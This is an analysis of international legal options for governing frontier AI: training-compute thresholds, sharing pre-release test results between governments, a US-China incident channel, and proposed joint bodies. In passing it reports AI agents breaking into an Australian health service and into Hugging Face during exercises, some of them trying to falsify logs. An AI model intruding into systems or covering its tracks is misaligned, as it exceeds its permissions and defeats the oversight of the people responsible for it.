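China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to AI offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. During inspections, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Officials could probably also ask how much computing power a provider used, though the Measures do not mention it. The security assessments focus more on forbidden content than on whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

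The Measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. For those training runs, the government would have to rely on much vaguer laws, such as the National Security Law of 2015, which provides for security reviews of key technologies and requires companies to assist the security agencies. Officials must also review the energy use of large data centres before construction, which lets planners influence how much computing capacity exists and where.

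None of these rules sets a limit in FLOP. Even so, a Chinese developer would be unlikely to defy an instruction from the central government, or to win in court if it did. This may reassure a foreign party when it signs an agreement, but that party would find an unpublished instruction hard to verify, and Beijing could easily withdraw it. A permit requirement would be better. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, the State Council can create one by regulation, without waiting for the legislature, where no statute already governs the matter. A Chinese permit requirement for runs above 10^27 FLOP could therefore come into force much faster than an American one.

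### The clauses and the powers

The table covers only the power to make companies comply. It excludes training runs by the armed forces, which governments control directly, and the question of whether officials may share the figures they collect with another country. "Arguable" means that a government could cite existing law but might lose if a developer challenged it, or would be using a power designed for something else.

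| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting clause (every run above 10^26 FLOP) | Arguable power: section 705, if Congress has kept it in force | Existing power for models meant for the EU market; new law needed for pure research | New law needed | Arguable power: inspections of public services, national security law |
| Sharing clause (test results before release) | Arguable power: section 705 again; the 2026 framework is voluntary | Existing power to obtain results; arguable before release | New law needed | Existing power for assessments of public services; arguable for tests of cyberattack or weapons abilities |
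| Cap clause (no run above 10^27 FLOP without joint approval) | New law needed | New law needed | New law needed, except in a short emergency | Arguable power by security order; new regulation needed for a lasting cap |

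## When one government may pass model information to another

Suppose a developer in California finds in testing that its new model can break into a hospital's network with little human help. The developer gives the US government's testing centre a report containing a score, an account of how the test worked, the size of the training run and an appendix with the working attack. The sample agreement's sharing clause then requires the United States to pass the results to the other parties before the model is released, but the officials who hold the report may be forbidden to send it abroad.

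The obstacles depend on the kind of information.

| Information | What it reveals | What usually stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alert | That a model has caused or may cause harm, and where | Classification, if an intelligence agency discovered the incident |
| Compute figure | The size of a training run | Commercial confidentiality |
| Test result | What a model can do, and sometimes how to make it do so | Commercial confidentiality; for dangerous details, export control and classification |
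| Model weights | The model itself | Export control and the owner's refusal |

Alerts are the easiest model information to pass on because they can leave out how the model works. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A US official could have told Australia the time, the servers affected and the suspected cause in a few lines.

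A reported compute total can help a rival estimate how much data a model was trained on. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the rival can guess from the model's speed and price that it has about one trillion parameters, a reported total of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP implies 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12), or about 17 trillion tokens. The parties could make this estimate less precise by reporting compute in bands, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would still show that a run had crossed the threshold.

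The sharing clause does not cover model weights, and the drafters would be wise to keep them out, because a government that obtains the weights can run the model, copy it or remove its safeguards.

### The report's route out of the United States

The first obstacle may be the developer's contract with the testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, under its earlier name, the centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such a contract can restrict who sees the results. If it is a cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories often use, a statute also forbids the laboratory to disclose its partner's trade secrets. A company whose secrets leaked could stop supplying models, since the testing is voluntary.

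If the company does not consent, the main barrier to sharing its information is the Trade Secrets Act. A federal employee who discloses confidential business information "to any extent not authorized by law" can be dismissed and imprisoned for up to a year. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which arose from Chrysler's attempt to block the release of reports about its workforce, the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on a power that Congress granted. A non-binding memorandum therefore cannot authorise disclosure, but a statute or a self-executing treaty could. It is doubtful whether an executive agreement made on the President's authority alone could, so few officials would want to rely on one.

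Other rules depend on how the government obtained the report. Information collected under section 705 of the Defense Production Act stays confidential if the company asks, unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. A President could probably make that finding to warn Britain about a new kind of cyberattack. The finding would be much harder to justify for sharing an American company's test results with China.

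The Export Control Reform Act bars public disclosure of information from licence applications and investigations unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release is in the national interest. A confidential transfer to another government is arguably not public disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

Whether a report needs an export licence depends on what it contains. A score is not controlled technology, since nobody can build anything with it. The appendix may be controlled, because the Commerce Department restricts exports of some hacking software and the technology for developing it. Its rules exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, which makes alerts easier to share. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen have no such exemption and could need a licence from Commerce, or from the State Department if they amounted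 to weapons data. Exceptions for cooperating governments cover many transfers to allies but not to China.

In January 2025, Commerce adopted a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic suggests that Commerce may again try to restrict a particular model at very short notice.

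Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the company's own report does not become classified just because it is alarming. But the National Security Agency would have to approve any transfer of the results of its classified cyberattack tests, and the recipient would have to agree to protect them, usually under a security agreement. The United States has such agreements with many allies but not with China.

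The Atomic Energy Act sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons designs, which are secret from the moment anyone produces them, even in a private laboratory. If a model's answers contained such a design, officials could share it only with a country that has a suitable agreement under the Act, such as Britain, which has had one since 1958.

A willing developer can avoid much of this by sending the report to both governments itself. The Trade Secrets Act binds federal employees and does not stop a company from disclosing its own secrets, so the company mainly has to check the appendix against the export rules.

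If a developer did not consent, Congress would need to authorise the transfer, and it has already done something similar for medicines. Since 2012 the Food and Drug Administration has been able to give foreign regulators trade secrets from its inspections. It must first certify that the foreign government can protect the information and obtain a written agreement that it will. A statute on AI test results could closely follow these rules.

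### Article 78 of the AI Act

In Europe the same report would fall under Article 78 of the AI Act, which obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Officials may request only data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Under paragraph 5, the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information abroad on four conditions:

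- the exchange is necessary
- it follows the relevant provisions of international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a regulatory authority of a non-EU country
- a confidentiality arrangement with that country guarantees adequate protection

The condition about regulatory authorities could make it harder to share information with the Union's closest partners. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models but do not regulate anyone, so a developer wanting to withhold its results from them could argue that neither qualifies. The Commission would probably reply that a government may designate a technical body to act for its regulators. It would be safer to send the report to a department with regulatory powers, such as the US Commerce Department, and let that department consult its testers. The Cyberspace Administration of China would meet the regulatory condition more easily than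 either body, since it regulates AI services. China would have more difficulty showing adequate protection, because its law requires organisations to assist the security agencies.

Article 78 also preserves officials' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings across borders, so an incident alert should be easier to share than a full test report. The confidentiality arrangement does not have to be a treaty, but the Commission would still need the Council's approval.

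The larger problem is that paragraph 5 permits sharing without requiring it. If the Union accepted the sharing clause as drafted, it would have to send the other parties every result, including those its officials could not lawfully send. To avoid this conflict, either the clause would have to include the conditions of Article 78 or the Union would have to amend the Act.

### China's approvals

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. It also protects "work secrets", a lower category of official information whose release would do some harm. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. They also need official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body, and the fine for a serious violation can reach 5 million yuan.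 A foreign testing institute is not a law enforcement body, so a Chinese developer might lawfully answer its questions without this approval, but a prudent developer would ask the Chinese government first.

These laws mostly restrain companies and junior officials. The central government can approve a transfer, so the laws would not prevent it from carrying out the sharing clause, but they would give it convenient grounds for refusing.

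Foreign governments can learn a good deal about Chinese models without asking, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. But the sharing clause requires results before release, when the weights can't yet be downloaded. Open publication may also end, since Chinese authorities have discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most capable models, as Quartz (2026) reported in July.

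### What friendly governments have promised

The UK–US memorandum of April 2024 is the closest existing text to the sharing clause. According to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the two countries' institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and consider exchanging staff. They also intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so every obstacle described above still applies, and a developer could still block a transfer through its contract. The official summary in UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also mentions sharing access to models, which the minister's list does not.

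The institutes went further than the joint test they had promised. In late 2024, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published the results. The developers had given both institutes access, so neither government had to share a company's secrets against its wishes. The tests are therefore good evidence that sharing works when companies agree, but they don't show what would happen if a company refused.

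The two countries signed a broader technology memorandum in September 2025. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the institutes are to work towards best practices in measurement, improve understanding of the most advanced models and exchange talent. The passage on the institutes contains no promise to share test results or access to models. The memorandum creates no legal obligations, and either side can end it by written notice, which normally takes effect after 180 days. It takes effect only alongside progress on a separate trade deal, so a dispute about tariffs or food standards could hold up cooperation on AI testing. In December 2025 news organisations reported that Washington had paused work on the memorandum over such disagreements.

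The wider network of national AI institutes avoids most secrecy problems by testing models whose weights are public. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests and compared results, which varied with small differences in method. Members learn from such exercises how far to trust each other's scores.

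Days after Anthropic disabled its two newest models on the Commerce Department's order, European leaders at the June 2026 G7 summit in France asked for access to the models themselves. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called it a "mutual interest" that European citizens and companies could safely use the best models. The leaders hoped that Washington would treat Europe as a "trusted partner", a status that might apply to countries or to individual companies. They wanted the models partly to strengthen defences against cyberattacks.

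Commerce could grant such a status without a treaty by changing its rules to exempt named countries or companies from export licence requirements. It could withdraw the exemption just as easily. Even permanent access would not satisfy the sharing clause, because customers who use a released model learn nothing about the tests that came before release.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

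Washington and Beijing have no comparable record of cooperation. Their last official AI dialogue had taken place in May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold a new one (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent then discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports in one sentence.

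The Washington summit then took place from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | United States | China |
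|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

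The two versions are nearly identical except for the names. China's foreign ministry neither adopted nor rejected the term "super intelligence". It said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Both lists record a decision to set up a channel, but neither requires anyone to use it. If an American model damaged a Chinese power station and the US government did not tell China, it would break no promise in either list. Under the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but the list provides for no further document on AI. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement, and the lists published hours later did not change that in law.

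Neither government has published a threshold for sending an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found that public statements still did not specify a threshold, staffing or a procedure for responding to an alert. The article cites the writer Christopher LaRoche, who fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

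Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, would include any case in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would cover the Australian incident, but Chan's probably would not, since OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed. A low threshold gives earlier warning but would oblige both sides to reveal many minor but embarrassing incidents. Chan's threshold seems more realistic for two rivals, at least to begin with.

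Triolo also thinks each country first needs a domestic rule requiring major developers to report serious incidents. California has one, but developers report to a state office, and foreign governments have no right to the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that presidents can create a channel, but that it will work only if agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

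Earlier channels offer some guidance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of strategic ballistic missile launches. Officials do not have to argue about whether a launch has happened. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) treats the agreement as a model of technical cooperation that can survive extreme political tension, and notes that more intrusive plans for exchanging launch data failed. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes a working group on threats to computer systems that Washington and Moscow announced in 2013. The group belonged to a presidential commission that Washington suspended in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

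Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer as a model the maritime safety talks that the American and Chinese armed forces have held since 1998. They recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope. However, China cancelled those talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in 2024. This is a weakness in the model, because an AI channel would need to stay open during such disputes.

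### What the November meetings produced

Bessent had said that the American side expected to discuss pre-release checks on advanced models and human authority over important decisions. Pre-release checks are close to what the sharing clause covers. China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The account also mentioned an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole.

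The next day, Bessent gave two different descriptions of the understanding on military AI, which neither government had put in writing. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of human involvement in "any military decisions", then says no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chooses its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

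Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US and Chinese officials were to hold their own dialogue on 27 November, and preparations were being made through the two countries' trade consultations, Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported.

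The summit therefore gave the channel more political support but no published rules. The United States also seems unwilling to share much more than alerts. After the September meeting, Trump said of the American lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China regards the UN as the main channel for governing AI, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). An agreement limited to warnings would be compatible with both positions.

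### Binding models for alerts and confidential files

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. It acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties.

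If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety, a state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then its likely cause and development. Each party names a contact point. The recipients may use the information freely unless the notifying state supplied it in confidence.

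An AI version of the nuclear treaty could require notice whenever a frontier model under one party's jurisdiction has entered computer systems in another party's territory without permission, or is likely to, and could cause serious harm there. The nuclear treaty shows that rivals can accept such a duty without a numerical threshold. But it works partly because other countries can detect radiation even if the government responsible says nothing. An intrusion by a model may leave no such evidence. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. The nuclear treaty also makes notification voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons, and governments would probably want the same exception for military AI.

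Tax authorities offer a better precedent for sharing confidential files. More than 100 jurisdictions exchange bank account data every year under an OECD standard. The underlying treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, requires the recipient to keep the data secret, limits its use mainly to tax purposes and forbids passing it to a third country without the sending country's consent. Governments also assess each other's data security and can stop sending data. After hackers stole files on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency in 2019, Switzerland sent Bulgaria no account data that autumn.

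American tax law forbids officials to disclose tax returns but allows disclosure to foreign authorities under a tax treaty or information agreement, within that agreement's terms. There is no such provision for AI. The United States and China have had a tax treaty with an exchange clause since the 1980s, so mutual distrust does not rule out sending confidential files.

Under the tax model, a state need not supply information that would reveal a trade secret. This exception rarely matters in tax, because an account balance is not a trade secret. If the drafters of an AI agreement copied it, a developer could claim that nearly everything in a test report is a trade secret, and the sharing clause would then require very little.

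### Confidentiality terms for the sharing clause

The following terms combine these models with the limits in American, European and Chinese law.

1. *Use.* The receiving party shall use the information only to assess and reduce risks to public safety or national security. It shall not use the information to develop a model or to help any company compete.
2. *Access.* Only officials whom the receiving party has named may see the information. None of them may work for an AI developer at the same time or for two years afterwards.
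3. *Protection.* The receiving party shall protect the information at least as strictly as its own confidential business information and shall exempt it from laws on public access to documents.
4. *Onward transfer.* The receiving party shall not pass the information to another government, an international body or a company without the supplying party's written consent.
5. *Omissions.* A party may leave out model weights, source code and details that would enable a reader to carry out an attack or make a weapon. It shall still supply the result and the test method, and describe in general terms what it has left out.
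6. *Notice to the developer.* The supplying party shall tell the developer what it has sent and to whom, unless doing so would endanger an investigation or national security.
7. *Leaks.* The receiving party shall report any unauthorised disclosure within 24 hours. The supplying party may suspend further sharing until the receiving party has corrected the cause.
8. *National law.* Before ratifying, each party shall ensure that its law permits the disclosures this clause requires.
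9. *Duration.* These duties continue after a party leaves the agreement.

In the hospital case, term 5 would let the United States send the score and the test method but withhold the appendix. The other governments would learn that such a model was coming and could warn their hospitals, but they could not repeat the attack to see which systems it worked on. The United States might share the appendix separately with an ally under a security agreement.

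Term 8 would take the most work in the United States, because Congress would have to pass a statute overriding the Trade Secrets Act for these transfers. The EU would need a confidentiality arrangement with every other party under Article 78, and the Commission would have to be satisfied that China would adequately protect the information.

Compliance with Term 1 is the hardest to verify. An American official could not tell whether a Chinese counterpart had shown a test method to a Chinese developer, and a Chinese official would have the same doubt about Americans. The parties could start by sharing alerts and computing power figures given as ranges, which would do limited damage if they leaked, and then add test results for one danger at a time. The first test results might best cover biological weapons, since neither government gains if a private group learns how to make one.

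## Proposed institutions and how much decision-making states can hand to them

The cap clause depends on a joint body that nobody has created. The parties to the sample agreement would have to settle which governments sit on it, how they vote, and whether a decision binds countries that opposed it. Researchers' proposals differ widely. One would let the United States and China change the limits for every member. Another would have an agency only certify that each country regulates its own developers properly. A body that can act without new approval from national parliaments responds faster to new technology, but American and European courts are more likely to object to it.

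### A council of two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give the most power to the fewest governments. The authors believe that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, so they propose strict limits. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the ceiling in the cap clause. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unsupervised. Training some models that anyone can already download took more computation than the upper limit allows, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

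Member governments would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require all but the smallest clusters to be kept in monitored facilities. Clusters elsewhere could be no larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. The United States and China would be the council's first members. Changes to the thresholds would need a majority, so either country could veto them while the council had only two members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and they expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly all the others. But those other countries would be committing to thresholds that two foreign governments could change. Admitting more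 members to the council would ease this problem, but each new member could block changes if decisions still had to be unanimous, and under majority voting the new members could outvote the United States or China.

A similar draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its notes describe the thresholds as best guesses and suggest that a final treaty might leave them out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. The commentary on *Article III* adds that an AI treaty would have to create its own agency. The nuclear treaty could use the IAEA, which had existed since 1957.

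People often call such an agency "an IAEA for AI", which can give a misleading idea of the IAEA's powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) lists inspecting facilities and verifying non-proliferation among the IAEA's core powers. The IAEA's board can report a country that breaks the rules to the Security Council, but the agency cannot license power stations or close reactors. A joint body that approved individual training runs would have more power over AI companies than the IAEA has over nuclear ones.

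### Certifying countries instead of companies

Certification leaves more decisions with national governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor and certify national regulatory systems. Each government would still regulate its own developers, under rules that became stricter in stages. A company might at first only notify its government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually have to wait for approval. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of AI institutes and the international AI summits, perhaps over decades.

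A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part by barring those without a certified system from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Most of the legal power for this plan already exists, because exporting countries would enforce the agency's decisions through their own licensing laws. The US Commerce Department could refuse licences for chips going to an uncertified country, and the Dutch government could do the same for chipmaking machines. But the threat of losing certification would put little pressure on a country that can supply itself, such as the United States, and its effect on China will weaken as China's own chip industry improves.

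Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system called jurisdictional certification in 2023. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified jurisdictions or to import goods made with those jurisdictions' AI. The import ban would need a defence under world trade law, probably the exception for essential security interests.

One model for certification is the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. It has no founding treaty and decides by consensus, yet banks take its lists seriously. Certifying "jurisdictions" rather than states would make it easier to include Taiwan, which belongs to the task force's Asia-Pacific partner group under the name Chinese Taipei.

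Countries with large markets could apply similar pressure to companies directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. Each country could impose these conditions under its own law, without giving an international body any power.

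Certification would work well for the reporting clause, because an agency can check whether a country has a reporting law and enforces it. Certification does not fit the cap clause as drafted, because a certified government would approve its own companies' largest runs, while the clause gives that decision to all the parties together.

### Institutes with the power to pause a run

Scholefield and colleagues propose making development above a compute threshold conditional on audits of the model and of the developer's management and information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

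The existing network of AI institutes could not order a pause in a training run, since it has no legal personality and the American and British institutes test models only with developers' consent. Legislatures could give each institute the power to pause runs in its own country. This would require only ordinary statutes and give foreign officials no say, but each institute would be judging companies that its own government might depend on. If the whole network voted on pauses instead, the British and Japanese institutes could help stop a run in Texas, and the United States would have handed part of its regulatory power to foreign officials.

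Other plans would take the largest training runs away from private companies. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil to let only a multinational consortium develop models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and one by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues to give a joint laboratory any work above a "tolerable" level of risk. Governments that owned such a laboratory could stop its training runs as its managers, but they would still need national laws to forbid runs by anyone else.

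| Proposal | Who decides | What a decision does | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council, at first the United States and China | Sets the rules for all members | Every member government |
| Belfield | An International AI Agency | Certifies a country's regulation | Governments that export chips |
| Trager and colleagues | An international organisation | Certifies a jurisdiction | Members, through import and export rules |
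| Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI institutes | Pauses development | Governments where the developers are |
| Sample agreement | A joint body of the parties | Approves a run above 10^27 FLOP | The government where the run takes place |

### Proposals made in 2026

By October 2026 more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also argues for a dedicated institution and notes that in July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose one. That proposal led to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no power to cap AI training.

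Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings are reason for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that rules can constrain how frontier AI is developed and deployed in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If Martin and Kelly are right, a joint body could rely on an auditor's findings instead of the developer's own account.

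The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes narrower proposals that an American and a Chinese expert made in September. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons. Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

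The two governments could carry out these proposals without creating an international body, and a non-binding text would be enough to start. A binding American promise might need approval from Congress, because it would restrict what the armed forces may do.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The reporting clause starts at 10^26 FLOP, so it would have missed these models, as would the Biden administration's reporting rule, which had the same threshold. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so a foreign government could easily have assumed that the clause covered them.

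Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, while still describing computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If a model needs 10^27 FLOP today, an equally capable one needs the following amount after *t* years:

FLOP needed = 10^27 ÷ 3^t

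Training an equally capable model would take 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. Within three years, a company could therefore train a model without telling any government, even though an equally capable one would need the joint body's approval today.

Belfield, however, expects the 10^26 threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few of the largest systems, and thought in 2024 that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030. A threshold has to rise as projects grow if it is meant to single out the largest ones, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to prevent a dangerous capability. The parties should decide which purpose they want it to serve before they argue about the number. Belfield also acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for institutions built around computing power.

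An agreement could measure something other than FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, some proposals count a model's parameters, which are harder to monitor, or the amount and quality of its training data, for which there is no standard measure. PauseAI would include expected capabilities but concedes that these are hard to predict. Cass-Beggs and colleagues rely on judgements of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk. These terms do not become outdated, but whoever applies them must judge each model separately. Anyone with the chip records can check a FLOP count, so a FLOP limit leaves international officials much less discretion.

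The speed of revision is therefore crucial for a FLOP threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think thresholds may need revising as often as every couple of months.

### Three ways to change a number

Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention, an ordinary amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Each state repeats its own approval procedure and remains bound by the old rule until it finishes.

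The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster method, called an "adjustment", for tightening the schedule for a chemical already on the list. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before a meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment with the support of two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries covered by a special provision and a majority of the other parties. The adjustment takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

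In 1992 the parties used this method to move the end of most CFC production in richer countries from 2000 to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals still requires an amendment that each country ratifies. The parties agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, but the US Senate did not approve that amendment until 2022. In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a powerful country would react to being outvoted.

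A treaty can also count silence as consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council can recommend a technical change to an annex, such as the list of controlled chemicals. The change takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If any party does, a conference of all the parties decides. In 2019 the conference made the first changes to that list, adding the Novichok nerve agents by consensus.

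Under the whaling convention of 1946, by contrast, an objection exempts only the country that makes it. If one government objects, the others have another 90 days to do the same. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales legally. Exempting only the objector protects each state's freedom but would work badly for the cap clause, because neither the United States nor China would accept a lower cap that didn't bind the other.

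### Lowering the ceiling from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP

Suppose the sample agreement has 30 parties, including the United States, China and the European Union. On 1 January 2028, its governing council recommends lowering the ceiling in the cap clause from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP. If the method requires a meeting of all the parties, they meet on 1 July.

| Method | When the new ceiling takes effect | Which parties it binds |
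|---|---|---|
| Amendment with ratification | March 2030 for the EU, if it needs 20 months, as it did for the AI convention | Those that have ratified |
| Adjustment, as for ozone | January 2029 | All 30, if at least 20 vote for it (with all voting) and the group majorities are met |
| Annex that one objection can stop | Late September 2028, with 90 days for objections and 180 days' notice | All 30, or none until a conference decides |
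| Annex with exemptions for objectors | End of March 2028, or end of June if anyone objects | All except the objectors |
| Decision by a two-member council | Whenever the council chooses | All 30 |

The delay matters because algorithms keep improving. If the computation needed for a given capability still falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of about 11 in the 26 months to March 2030. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then produce roughly the same capability as a run of 10^27 FLOP would have when the council made its recommendation. After more than two years, the parties would only be back at the level of protection they started with. Under the adjustment method, computation would become only three times as effective before the new ceiling applied, so the parties would keep a good part of the reduction.

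If the drafters copied the ozone rule without changes, 20 parties with no frontier developers could impose the new ceiling on the United States and China. Those two countries would probably demand that any majority include both of them, and an adjustment would then be no easier to pass than a decision of the two-member council.

The parties would also need a rule for runs already in progress. A run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, takes about 231 days. If a company started it in May 2028, the run would still be going when the annex changed in September. The parties could let such runs finish, but developers that expected a lower ceiling might then rush to start runs before it took effect.

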